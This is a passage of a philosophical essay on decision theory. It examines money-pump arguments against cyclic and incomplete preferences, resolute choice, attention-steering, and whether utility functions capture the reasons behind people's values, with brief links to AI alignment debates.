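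Letting chance act earlier avoids this problem in some cases. A coin toss might decide whether she reads a book about candour at breakfast, and so whether honesty or fear moves her when she sits down to write. "Sent Blunt out of honesty" could then be the result of a lottery. She couldn't use such a lottery to pick a letter, but she could still have a view about it. The mother's outcomes don't allow this because they mention the draw itself, and no earlier event could make Ann certain to win a fair draw.

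Dreier argued that preferences over nonsensical acts aren't very important. One way to support him is to stop requiring a person to rank such acts, and to require only that her preferences over the possible acts could be part of a complete ranking that meets the axioms. Many theorists treat ordinary gaps in preferences this way, according to the encyclopedia. The mother's preferences meet this weaker requirement, as the utilities 1, 1, 0 and 0 show. But her preferences over the four possible acts put few limits on the utilities. A fair draw could be worth 1,000 instead of 1. Ann's winning the draw could even be worth 3 and Ben's −1, since the toss would still average 1. Without the impossible acts, the mother still has a utility function, but it no longer measures how much fairness matters to her.

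Bolker and Jeffrey's theory avoids the contradiction because it needs no mixtures and a person ranks only propositions she thinks possible. "Ann's mother picks her, or Ben's mother picks him" is one such proposition, and would be true if the mother picked one of them and nobody yet knew which. If its two halves are equally good, Jeffrey's averaging condition requires the whole to be exactly as good as each half, and the mother can agree. She can still rank "Ann wins a fair draw, or Ben does" above it. Similarly, the writer can consider "I send Blunt out of honesty, or I send Gentle out of fear" without imagining a die. The theory seems the best choice for anyone who wants reasons to be part of outcomes, though, as noted earlier, its numbers are less definite than Savage's and it assigns probabilities to a person's own acts.

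### Predicting the next choice

The function that gives 1 to whatever the writer has done so far can't be used to predict what she will do next, because she hasn't yet done any of the things she might do. The version that AI Impacts uses for its twitching creature also covers situations that haven't arisen, but whoever writes it down must already know what the creature would do in each of them. Schwarz acknowledges that the philosophers' theory makes no predictions by itself. He says that if he wanted predictions, he would keep the rule of maximising expected utility and restrict the utility function.

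A restricted function can still predict many choices. For example, the economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura model people like Sen's dinner guest as ruling out the options a norm forbids on each menu, then choosing from the rest in the usual way. Once an observer has identified the norm, they can apply it to baskets the guest has never seen. The encyclopedia mentions a more general restriction, which allows extra detail in the outcomes only when the better fit outweighs the loss of simplicity.

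The same approach works for the writer when she ignores small differences in honesty. Let the utility of sending a letter be its kindness score, minus 10 if she passed over a letter at least 2 points more honest. With all three letters available, Balanced gets 2, Blunt 1 and Gentle −7, so she sends Balanced. Without Blunt, Gentle gets 3, so she sends Gentle. Both match her earlier choices. The function also makes predictions about letters it wasn't built from. If her drafts are Blunt, Stiff (2 for honesty and 1.9 for kindness) and Gentle, the function predicts that she will send Stiff, and if she loses Blunt, that she will send Gentle. These predictions could be wrong. But they come from the rule about honesty and kindness, so anyone who knew the rule could make them without the utility function.

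Her choices between letters don't determine the numbers, because any deduction greater than 2 would lead to the same choices as a deduction of 10. The numbers start to matter when there is risk. Suppose she can either paste Blunt into her email or ask the program to attach Balanced, with some chance that it attaches Gentle by mistake. If the deduction is 10, she should use the program as long as the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 9. If it is 101, the chance must be below 1 in 100. An observer would have to watch her take or refuse risks like this one to find out which deduction is closer to hers.

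The observer would also need to know whether the deduction applies when Gentle goes out by mistake, because then she hasn't chosen it over Blunt. If she is trying not to mislead her friend, the deduction applies, because he gets the same letter either way. If she is trying not to choose evasively, it doesn't, and she should use the program however unreliable it is. Her earlier choices fit both descriptions, so the observer would have to ask her what she was attending to.

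## Is someone without a utility function open to exploitation?

Even if people's values don't fit a utility function, a critic can argue that they should. The critic's argument is that anyone who violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions will accept some series of trades, called a money pump, that is certain to leave her worse off, however her values feel to her.

The writer who ignores small differences in honesty is an easy target. Suppose she has given all three letters to a courier, who charges a dollar to change which one he will deliver. At first he is due to deliver Blunt. She prefers Balanced to Blunt, so she pays a dollar to switch. She prefers Gentle to Balanced, so she pays another dollar. But Blunt is so much more honest than Gentle that she pays a third dollar to switch back. The courier is due to deliver Blunt again, she is 3 dollars poorer, and he can repeat the offers.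 (If a switch is worth less than a dollar to her, he can charge a cent.)

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the fullest defence of the argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He uses the pump to argue that the preferences themselves are irrational. He doesn't claim that people often lose money this way, and he cites evidence that they don't let anyone pump them continuously. His argument relies on two principles. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. The second is that preferences that would force a person to be irrational in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. Economists put the idea to more practical use. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), for example, uses scanner data to measure how inconsistent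 shoppers' purchases are.

### Seeing the trades coming

The writer could avoid the courier's pump by thinking ahead. She knows that if she switches to Gentle, she will pay to return to Blunt. So accepting Gentle in place of Balanced would leave her with Blunt, at a total cost of 3 dollars. She does better to stop at Balanced, having paid 1 dollar for a letter she prefers to Blunt. Gustafsson accepts this reply. He also thinks that losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. He therefore uses a different series of offers that exploits even people who know exactly which offers are coming. The courier is again due to deliver Blunt.

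1. She can pay a dollar to have Blunt delivered, with no further offers.
2. If she declines, she can switch to Gentle for free.
3. If she declines again, she can switch to Balanced for free.

If she declines all three offers, Blunt goes out and she pays nothing. But she would accept the third, because she prefers Balanced to Blunt. So at the second offer she is choosing between Gentle and Balanced, and she would take Gentle. That makes the first offer a choice between Gentle for free and Blunt for a dollar. She prefers Blunt, so she pays a dollar for the letter she already had.

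If the writer's rule takes account of every letter she could still send, she avoids losing money in the earlier series of offers but can lose it in another. In the earlier series, she could still send Blunt at the second offer, so she would rule out Gentle, wait for the third offer and get Balanced for free. But suppose the courier is due to deliver Gentle and offers a free switch to Balanced. He tells her that if she declines he will offer Blunt, and that if she accepts he will offer Gentle back for a dollar. Because Blunt is available, she rules out Gentle and switches to Balanced. She can then no longer send Blunt, so she compares Balanced only with Gentle, and pays a dollar to get Gentle back. She could avoid this by comparing only the letters she predicts she would end up with, but then she would lose money in the earlier series.

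The argument against cycles is therefore strong, provided that the cycle is real. Gustafsson, much like Broome, treats two outcomes as different when it can be rational to care about the difference. The argument then doesn't apply to Sen's dinner guest. It doesn't apply to Maurice either, unless he would choose mountaineering even over an evening at home that wasn't cowardly. This way of distinguishing outcomes helps the writer less, because her friend receives the same letter whichever drafts she rejected.

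### Gaps in the ranking

If a writer finds neither Blunt nor Gentle better, her preferences don't form a cycle. She can still lose by swapping Candid for Gentle and then Gentle for Blunt, which she likes less than Candid, but she doesn't have to make either swap. Gustafsson admits that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the writer may stop after the first swap, and the exploiter will only have traded Gentle for Candid.

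He argues that a rational person would avoid even the first swap. Making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of them must be. It can't be the second, because by then Candid is gone and she doesn't prefer Gentle to Blunt, so it must be the first. And since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what someone actually does later, the first swap is irrational even if she stops there. More generally, she should decline any trade that could leave her with something worse than she would otherwise have and couldn't leave her with anything better.

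An exploiter can use this caution against her. Suppose she still couldn't rank the two letters if she gained or lost a dollar or two. The courier, who is due to deliver Blunt, announces four offers.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blunt, and she pays $1 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Blunt, and she pays $2 | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Gentle for free | She gets offer 4 |
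| 4 | Gentle, and she pays $1 | Blunt for free |

At offer 4 she might accept or decline. So if she declines offer 3, she could end up paying a dollar for Gentle, and she couldn't end up with anything she prefers to getting Gentle for free. Being cautious, she would accept offer 3. Her choice at offer 2 is then between paying 2 dollars for Blunt and getting Gentle for free, and again she might choose either. So if she declines offer 1, she could end up paying 2 dollars for Blunt, and she couldn't end up with anything she prefers to paying 1 dollar for Blunt. She therefore accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar for Blunt, which she could have kept for nothing.

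*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) proposes a simple way to avoid exploitation, which is never to choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. A writer who follows this policy declines offer 1. She also declines offer 2, because paying 2 dollars for Blunt is worse than paying 1. At offer 3 she may take Gentle for free. If she declines it, she won't pay a dollar for it at offer 4, so she gets Blunt for free.

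Thornley also shows that the policy never requires anyone to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own choices. Suppose it did require this. She has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. She prefers B to C, but the policy forbids B because B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. She would then have foreseen that turning down A could only get her something worse, and she would have kept A.

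Gustafsson objects that options a person turned down earlier are like sunk costs. At offer 4 she can no longer have Gentle for free, so he sees nothing irrational in paying a dollar for it, given that she doesn't prefer Blunt. He may be right, but the policy can protect her even if rationality doesn't require it, and she only has to follow it when her preferences leave the choice open. People seem able to use such supplementary rules. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) cites research that explains much human behaviour as choice in two stages: people first find the options that no other option beats, then use a secondary criterion to pick one. I also find it hard to believe that swapping Candid for Gentle is irrational for someone certain she will stop there. I think Gustafsson's argument for completeness is much weaker than his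 argument against cycles, because a person can reject his principle about past options and lose nothing.

Some AI safety researchers had claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent without a utility function will throw away something it values. Thornley replied that no theorem proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses, and money-pump arguments need further assumptions that may be false. A commenter answered with a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cycles in its preferences. Thornley accepted the proof, but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than having a utility function.

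Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns Thornley's policy into a formal rule. Of the plans an agent finds acceptable now, it may pick any that it didn't rank below another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule avoid sure losses, in many cases even when they are uncertain what will happen. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, had argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences either follows a plan worse than another available to it or ends up filling in the gaps. Petersen answers the second possibility with a mule that can't rank hay and water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could just as acceptably have gone to the water. A commenter objected that this only moves the filling-in to the start. That seems to describe fairly how the mule behaves once it has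 picked a plan, but picking hay today doesn't commit it to thinking hay better than water, or to picking hay again tomorrow.

These results may not apply to everyone. Thornley and Petersen both assume an agent with no cycles of strict preference, but *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds gaps and failures of transitivity together in its experimental data. It notes that preferences with both gaps and cycles are coherent in principle, though nobody has yet developed a theory of them that has the form common to the standard models of risk.

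### Trades that involve chance

Gustafsson gives a similar money pump for people who violate independence. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1 in 3 chance of $3 million to a 2 in 3 chance of $1 million. She has a ticket with a 2 in 3 chance of getting through a first draw and then an even chance of winning $3 million, which is a 1 in 3 chance overall. A seller tells her that if she gets through the first draw, he will offer her $1 million for the ticket. She knows she would accept, so her ticket amounts to a 2 in 3 chance of $1 million. She likes that less than the original gamble, so she pays him a small fee now not to make the offer. But she could have kept the original gamble for free by declining the offer.

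This argument needs few assumptions, but it applies only to people whose preferences reverse in this way. The independence condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also rules out some ties, such as the writer's indifference between two email programs whose small risks she ignores. Gustafsson assumes completeness to exclude such ties, so this part of his argument depends on his case against gaps in preferences. He doesn't count the mother's coin toss as a violation, because he too treats fairness as part of the outcome.

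Suppose a writer has a gap in her preferences between two letters, Blunt and Gentle, so that adding a dollar to either one wouldn't make her prefer it to the other. A coin decides which letter she sends. Under the first arrangement, heads means Blunt and tails means Gentle. Under the second, the letters are swapped and she gets a dollar however the coin lands. The second gives her the same chance of each letter, plus a dollar. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, she doesn't prefer what she gets to what the first arrangement would have given her. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality still requires her to prefer the second arrangement. If so, she can leave the letters unranked, but that doesn't justify turning down the dollar.

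The argument for continuity is the weakest. Someone who gives honesty lexical priority would pay a dollar to remove a one-in-a-billion chance that her email program attaches Gentle instead of Warm, and she would pay the same dollar however small the chance was. This isn't a sure loss, because she gets something for her money. Gustafsson calls his argument "almost a money-pump argument", and it needs an extra principle against paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the others, and that a rule that breaks only continuity can be safe from sure losses. He also says that someone who would pay any amount for a tiny change in the odds seems fanatical, though an infinite difference in value might justify it. This is a reasonable worry about lexical priority, but a separate one from exploitation.

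### Keeping to a plan

A person with cyclic preferences could also decide in advance to decline every offer and stick to that decision. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach, called *resolute choice*. If the writer resolves to send Blunt and turns down Balanced when the courier offers it, she pays nothing.

Gustafsson considers several versions of this reply. If she keeps to the plan while still preferring Balanced, she acts against her own preference, which he thinks is irrational. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants Balanced, she avoids exploitation by giving up her cyclic preferences, as his argument says she should. She might instead care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, but he asks why an earlier plan should matter once her reasons for making it no longer apply.

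A person's values may sometimes answer that question. DesRoches (2020), in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, discusses temptation rather than money pumps. His example is Joe, who is committed to his health and will choose between cake and fruit 100 times. Each time, he prefers to have cake now and fruit on every other occasion. If he always acts on that preference, he will eat 100 slices of cake, although even with the cake in front of him he would rather have 100 pieces of fruit. If Joe could foresee his weakness but not resist it, he might drink a litre of water before lunch to dull his craving, but he does better if he can keep to his plan to eat fruit.

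DesRoches doesn't think Joe must eat fruit every time. The plan may allow some cake, and Joe may reconsider whether he values his health so much. He may also make an exception for an unusually strong desire, as long as he would be willing to act on every desire that strong.

Joe still cares about his health when he reaches the counter, so his reason for making the plan still applies. But the writer's values don't favour keeping Blunt when the courier offers Balanced, because her rule for weighing honesty and kindness makes her prefer Balanced. She might also think that a good friend decides carefully what to say and then stops haggling over it. That would give her a reason to refuse the courier, but it would be an additional value that doesn't follow from honesty and kindness.

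### Steering her attention

A seller who can change what someone attends to can exploit her even if her preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the writer has lost Balanced and is about to send Blunt. As in Dietrich and List's theory, her priorities are fixed, but her ranking of the letters depends on what she attends to. The courier describes how much her friend dreads criticism, so she attends only to kindness and pays him a dollar to switch to Gentle. He then says that her friend asked for honest feedback, so she attends only to honesty and pays him another dollar to switch back to Blunt. She has paid two dollars to end up with the letter she started with, although her ranking was complete and transitive at every moment and her priorities never changed.

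She could decline the first switch if she knew what he would say next. But foresight can also cost her money. Suppose she is attending to both criteria, so she prefers Blunt to Gentle, and she knows he is about to describe her friend's dread and offer her Gentle for free. She can predict that she will accept, so she might pay him a dollar to keep quiet and deliver Blunt. She could have had Blunt for free if she had been able to hear him out and decline.

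This doesn't make her preferences irrational by Gustafsson's standard, because he holds preferences fixed throughout each series of offers. A person with an ordinary utility function at every moment is just as exploitable if someone else can change that function between trades. So meeting the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions at each moment doesn't protect a person from sure loss unless her preferences also stay the same or she can resist changes to them.

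Joe's choice in the cafeteria is a milder case of the same problem. The economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues, whose argument DesRoches discusses, point out that Joe is more likely to choose cake when the cafeteria displays it prominently. Later, in front of a mirror, he attends to his waistline and regrets the choice. They think it isn't obvious that Joe reasons correctly at the mirror rather than in the cafeteria, since he also values spontaneity. DesRoches replies that a value commitment stays fairly stable across settings, even when Joe fails to act on it.

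Attention-based values can give a person some protection for the same reason. If the writer has a settled policy of attending to honesty whenever she criticizes a friend's work, she should do so whether or not the courier mentions it. If he gets her to forget it, he is exploiting a lapse from her policy. The policy doesn't protect her completely. It may not determine how much attention to give each criterion, and he may steer her by telling her true, relevant things, such as that her friend is in mourning.

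Steering may also be easier to defend when the person has no ranking of the options. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) argues that the principle that descriptions shouldn't affect choices assumes complete preferences, and that some framing effects can be rational if completeness is rejected. If the writer can't rank Blunt and Gentle, letting the courier's remarks decide needn't be a mistake. She can also follow Thornley's policy and refuse to pay to get Blunt back after giving it up when it was free, which doesn't go against any of her preferences. But if the courier's remarks make her strictly prefer Blunt, the policy would require her to act against that preference, and Thornley's proof no longer applies because her preferences have changed.

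### Should she change her values or her trades?

If the writer gave up her rule about small differences in honesty only to stop losing dollars, her new policy would be instrumental, like that of Edelman's employee with the strict boss. Gustafsson takes the loss as a sign that something is wrong with the preferences. He says his argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects, so he isn't offering her avoiding the loss as a reason to give up the rule.

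The writer can ask what that would be in terms of friendship. She can see from the courier's offers that whichever letter she picks, there is another she would rather her friend received. If she attends to honesty and kindness for his sake, this is a reason to rethink the rule, even if nobody ever charges her for a switch. She may conclude that two small evasions together are as serious as one large one, and adopt a fixed standard of honesty. Or she may notice that the rule selects Balanced when she considers all three letters together, and decide that she needs nothing more from it. She would then keep the rule and stop dealing with the courier. Gustafsson would still call her preferences irrational, but to agree, she would have to share his view that a possible loss counts against them even if she never faces it.

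A writer who can't rank Blunt and Gentle has less reason to change her values, because she can avoid the loss by remembering what she has turned down. If she made up an exact weight for honesty to protect herself from exploitation, she would be claiming to know something about friendship that she doesn't.

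## What does a utility function leave out about the person it describes?

Suppose the writer gives up her rule about small differences in honesty and then meets all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. A utility function fits every choice she would make among her letters and the gambles over them, with 1 for Balanced, 0.6 for Blunt and 0 for Gentle. An observer who knew these numbers could predict which of these gambles she would take. He might also know something about her mind, depending on what a utility is.

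### A summary of choices or a cause of them

On the *as-if* reading, utilities summarise a pattern of choice, so saying that Balanced has a higher utility than Blunt means only that she would choose Balanced over Blunt. On the *realist* reading, utilities measure something in her, such as how much she wants each outcome, and this helps explain what she does. There is much the same disagreement about preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as the attitude of taking one option to be more desirable or choice-worthy than another, but leaves room for disagreement about what that attitude is.

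Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue against behaviourism, the view that preferences and beliefs only redescribe behaviour. Behaviourism has gone out of fashion in psychology but remains influential in economics, especially in revealed preference theory. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena that nobody can observe directly, like electrons or electromagnetic fields. They think mentalism fits the best scientific practice. They also reject the radical claim that economists should explain behaviour by processes in the brain.

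The mentalists have some support from the role preferences play in explaining choices. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, then "she sent Balanced because she preferred it" explains about as much as "the glass broke because it was fragile". But even if preferences are real mental states, it doesn't follow that utilities are. The writer may have a preference for Balanced over Blunt in her mind, while 0.6 is only a number a theorist worked out from her preferences.

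### One function, many minds

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that representing a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would do it, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem works only from preferences, so it still gives him his old utilities, which no longer describe what he wants.

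Holmes could want to harm Adler without ever acting on the wish, because desires affect more than choices. He might, for example, feel disappointed every time she escaped. Meacham and Weisberg note that beliefs, too, interact with emotions such as fear and anger. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. Ruling out a case like Holmes's requires a further assumption about how minds work, which the theorem doesn't supply. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, makes the same criticism of the probabilities that such theorems construct, which need not match a person's actual confidence.

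Preferences don't settle which rule a person follows, either. An earlier calculation showed that the writer could be multiplying one set of numbers instead of averaging another. Meacham and Weisberg do something similar with probabilities, by replacing every probability p below 1 with

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2.

A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 8. These numbers aren't probabilities, since some are negative and there is no upper limit, but they preserve the order of likelihood. A person whose degrees of belief were these numbers could have exactly the same preferences as someone with ordinary probabilities, if she combined her beliefs with her desires by a suitably different rule.

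Lyle Zynda responds by counting as real only what all such descriptions have in common. On his view, it is a fact about someone that she thinks rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it. Meacham and Weisberg object that this gives up too much. You would hardly have to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 instead of on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between staking it on Bush being an alien and on Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence seems to explain why the second choice is harder. Applying Zynda's approach to utilities as well would leave little beyond the writer's preferences themselves, which is roughly what the as-if reading offered.

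Meacham and Weisberg think that defining a person's utilities as whatever numbers the theorem produces would make the theory true but uninteresting. Some people, for example, will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Someone could insist that these people get more satisfaction from a bargain on groceries. But if utility includes every such habit and impulse, it becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". The advice to maximise utility is then empty, because everyone who has utilities in this sense already does so.

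The main thing a utility function leaves out about someone with values is whether she acts on them or consistently fails to. Suppose a writer always sends Gentle because she fears her friend's temper, and despises herself for it. Her choices are consistent, so a utility function fits them, and it gives Gentle the highest number. Meacham and Weisberg describe a similar case, in which Jones prefers to pour a glass of single malt down the sink even though drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. A puritanical utility maximiser could have the same preferences, so Jones would satisfy a rule that required only consistent preferences.

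Richard Jeffrey proposed describing weakness of will with a second ranking, in which a dieter who prefers the cake prefers not to have that preference. The second ranking would likewise record that the frightened writer wishes she didn't want to send Gentle. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the dieter still does as well as he can by his own preferences, so nobody could criticise him for eating the cake. The second ranking also doesn't record why the writer wishes she were different, which might be because she regards her preference as cowardly or merely as bad for her career.

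Even on the as-if reading, a utility function might be useful to the person it describes as a modest form of self-knowledge. It would show her that her preferences are consistent and give her a compact way to remember them when she faces a new gamble.

### Two writers and an assistant

Joan, another novelist, owes the same friend her comments on the same manuscript and has the same three letters to choose from. He introduces her to editors, and she wants him to go on doing so. She puts the chance of this at 0.9 if she sends Balanced, 0.7 if she sends Blunt, which might offend him, and 0.4 if she sends Gentle, because an editor would later point out the faults she had skipped. Nothing else about the letters matters to her, so she ranks every gamble by its average chance of keeping him. On a scale where Balanced is 1 and Gentle is 0, Blunt comes out at

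(0.7 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.6.

The writer has the same utilities, so the two women rank all three letters, and every lottery over them, in the same order. Both attend to honesty when they read his work, Joan because he drops people who flatter him and the writer because she thinks honesty is part of being his friend.

Edelman uses his interview questions to tell such people apart. The interviewer first asks why the policy is wise in this kind of situation. Someone who follows the policy to get a result, as Joan does, gives a few reasons that all point to one state of affairs. If the person holds it as a value, the reasons are scattered, and the person feels there are many more to discover. The writer might say that her friend can believe her when she praises him, that their conversations have become less guarded, and that she reads more carefully when she means to say what she thinks.

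The interviewer then asks Joan whether she would drop her policy and feel free to attend to something else if the benefits would come anyway, or if the policy had no effect on them. Joan would. Edelman wouldn't drop his own policy of choosing colleagues who are excited about the same long-term trends as he is. His teams seem to stay together longer as a result, but he says he would still hire this way if he knew they wouldn't. He also asks whether the person would gladly let a clone do the attending or automate its result, and whether she keeps checking on the result while she attends.

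He reports that the answers almost always agree, though he gives no figures, and they might mislead in some cases. A doctor may believe that watching for signs of pain is part of good medicine, and still welcome a machine that relieved her patients' pain without her. Welcoming it would be some evidence that her policy is instrumental, but she may do so because she cares about her patients rather than her own part in helping them. The question about the clone works best when the people she is attending to would be equally well off either way.

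Suppose an assistant had offered to read the manuscript and write the comments before either woman opened it, and its letter would have matched Balanced word for word. The friend has told them both that he doesn't mind who writes the comments, so accepting would deceive nobody, and Joan's chance of keeping him would still be 0.9. Joan would accept, because she would save an afternoon, which she values as much as another 0.05 chance of keeping him. The writer would rather read the manuscript and write the comments herself. She would be indifferent between the assistant's letter and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of sending her own Balanced and a 0.2 chance of sending Gentle.

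| Option | Original function | Joan | The writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, her own work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced, by the assistant | 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Blunt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gentle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original function covers only which letter the friend receives, so it gives both versions of Balanced the same number. That number is too high for one woman and too low for the other, and the function doesn't indicate which of them would accept.

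A decision theorist could reply that nobody expects a ranking of apples and pears to settle where a person puts mangoes. This is fair, but anyone who knew why each woman attended to honesty could have predicted her answer. The decision theorist could add that the offer of an assistant, like the question about the clone, concerns a choice, so the women do have different preferences, which a longer list of options reveals. That is also correct, so this example alone doesn't refute the behaviourist. A refutation would require two people who agree about every possible option but still differ in their reasons. Taylor's man with the cake may be such a case, but a behaviourist can always suspect that some further question would reveal a difference in what the man would choose before and after his conversation.

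### Putting her attention into the outcome

We can fix this by including who read the manuscript in each outcome. "He receives Balanced, and I read his manuscript myself" gets a utility of 1, and "he receives Balanced, and somebody else read it" gets 0.8. Such outcomes can introduce impossible lotteries, but if we set that problem aside, this function fits the writer's choices, including her refusal of the assistant. A similar function fits Joan's choices.

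Critics can answer that the repair makes the writer self-absorbed. If her aim is to have attended honestly to the manuscript, she is concerned with a fact about herself, and her friend merely gives her the occasion to bring it about. Someone who wanted above all to have been honest about something difficult would even have a reason to hope that the manuscript was bad, whereas a good friend would hope that it was good.

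The philosopher Bernard Williams made a related point in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), which discusses a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man is motivated by the thought that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". Williams was criticizing impartial moral theories, and the man's extra thought is about permission, not his own merits. But the writer would also have a thought too many if she read the manuscript while checking how attentively she was reading it.

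How serious a problem this is depends on how one interprets utility. On the as-if reading it isn't a problem, because nobody is claiming that she aims at the outcome with the highest number. The larger function is a record of her choices, and "I read his manuscript myself" is a label on one of its entries. But the function then doesn't explain why she refused the assistant.

A realist does want to explain it, and can say that a person can want something without thinking about it. A tennis player wants to win the point but watches the ball. Likewise, the writer may want to be a friend who reads carefully while attending only to the page. This seems right, and it answers the charge that she is self-absorbed. Her refusal of the assistant needn't be vain either, as long as she would let him do it if he were a much better reader and her friend badly needed the help. But then the function describes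 what she wants and not what she attends to. The difference hardly matters for the tennis player, since she watches the ball in order to win. An attention-based value is a matter of what a person attends to and why, so in the writer's case the function omits part of the value.

Edelman's questions distinguish the writer from someone who wants a record of her own honesty. Both would turn down the clone, because a clone's attention isn't theirs. But the second person would keep checking how honest she was being, and Edelman treats this divided attention as a sign that a policy is instrumental. In her case his questions give conflicting answers, and the one about attention seems more reliable. A choice between having attended and not having attended wouldn't distinguish the two women, since both would choose to have attended.

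### Preferences without reasons

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism. It argues that AI systems and institutions should serve what people value, and that utility functions and preference orderings are the wrong way to describe this because they record what a person chooses but not why. A ranking can't easily show that someone values honesty because it enables trust, that family matters to her as part of a flourishing life, or that she looks after her health to be there for her children. The omission matters most when people disagree. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because free speech helps people find the truth, while another ranks them the other way because harmful speech threatens people's dignity. Each side could argue with the other's reason, but if we have only the rankings, the disagreement looks like a difference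 in taste.

Two of their three personal examples are less of a problem for expected utility theory than they suggest, because the theory represents "in order to" reasons rather well, at least on the realist reading. If a mother gives a high utility to being there for her children and thinks that good health makes this more likely, the theory shows why she goes running. It would have represented Joan's reasons equally well if the outcomes had been whether she keeps her useful friend and how she spends her afternoon. The same is true of someone who values honesty only because it enables trust, and by Edelman's own test her honesty wouldn't be a value at all. The family example is the difficult one, because family life is part of a flourishing life rather than something that makes one more probable, as running does for good health. A theory that links acts to outcomes only by probabilities has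 no separate way to represent that relation.

Edelman and colleagues concede that one could encode justifications with "impractically large state spaces". Each state would have to specify which of a person's possible reasons apply. With 20 reasons that may or may not apply, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and a choice of three letters brings the total to over three million outcomes. Her preferences among these outcomes would show, for example, whether she would still send Blunt if her friend could never find out that Gentle had misled him.

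Size is only a practical objection, but there is also an objection in principle. Such a function would record what a person's preferences depend on, and people's preferences depend on many things they wouldn't offer as reasons. The frightened writer's choice of Gentle depends on her friend's temper. Another writer's choice might depend in the same way on her friend's grief. The second writer would defend her letter by mentioning the grief, but the first would be ashamed to mention the temper. To record this difference, we would have to add which dependences each writer endorses. That is further information about what she thinks is worth caring about, and once we include it, her reasons provide most of the description and the utilities add little.

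Defenders of utility functions can repeat that nobody designed them to represent a person's reasons. This fully answers a complaint about von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but it is less satisfactory when someone uses the theory to define rational choice. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes rational choice as responding properly to reasons, and calls this description accurate but unhelpful. On that description, the writer whose friend is in mourning may be choosing rationally and the frightened writer may not be, although one utility function could fit them both. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Decision Theory and Rationality* that no single account of utility, outcomes and choice over time lets decision theory serve all three of the purposes people have for it, one of which is to explain decisions.

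Anyone who offers a person's preferences as an account of her values can't give this reply either. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. Most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. A researcher who used preferences this way, and asked Joan and the writer only about the three letters, would conclude that they had the same values.

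## Can a fixed utility function cover noticing new options and revising one's values?

The writer had to think of Blunt, Balanced and Gentle before she could choose among them. Similarly, Edelman had to look for quips before he could choose one, and he thinks that deciding to look reveals more about him than which quip he chose. He also treats the options people find as evidence about their policies. Someone with a policy of being vulnerable should be able to list recent opportunities for it, including some they passed up.

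Representation theorems leave this work out, because they take the outcomes as given. A utility function can cover letters the writer hasn't thought of, in the sense that she would rank them if somebody showed them to her. But suppose two writers have the same function, with 1 for Balanced, 0.6 for Blunt and 0 for Gentle. One looks for wording that is both honest and bearable, and thinks of all three letters. The other looks only for faults to report, thinks of nothing but Blunt, and sends it. By her own standards her friend gets a worse letter, and her utilities don't explain why. (She isn't overlooking an option on her menu, as an attention filter would allow, because Balanced isn't on the menu until she writes it.)

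### Searching as an act

A decision theorist can extend the model by treating the search itself as an act. Suppose the writer has drafted Blunt and Gentle and wonders whether to spend another hour on the letter. If the hour has a chance p of producing Balanced and costs her c in utility, she should spend it when

p × (1 − 0.6) > c,

because without Balanced she would send Blunt.

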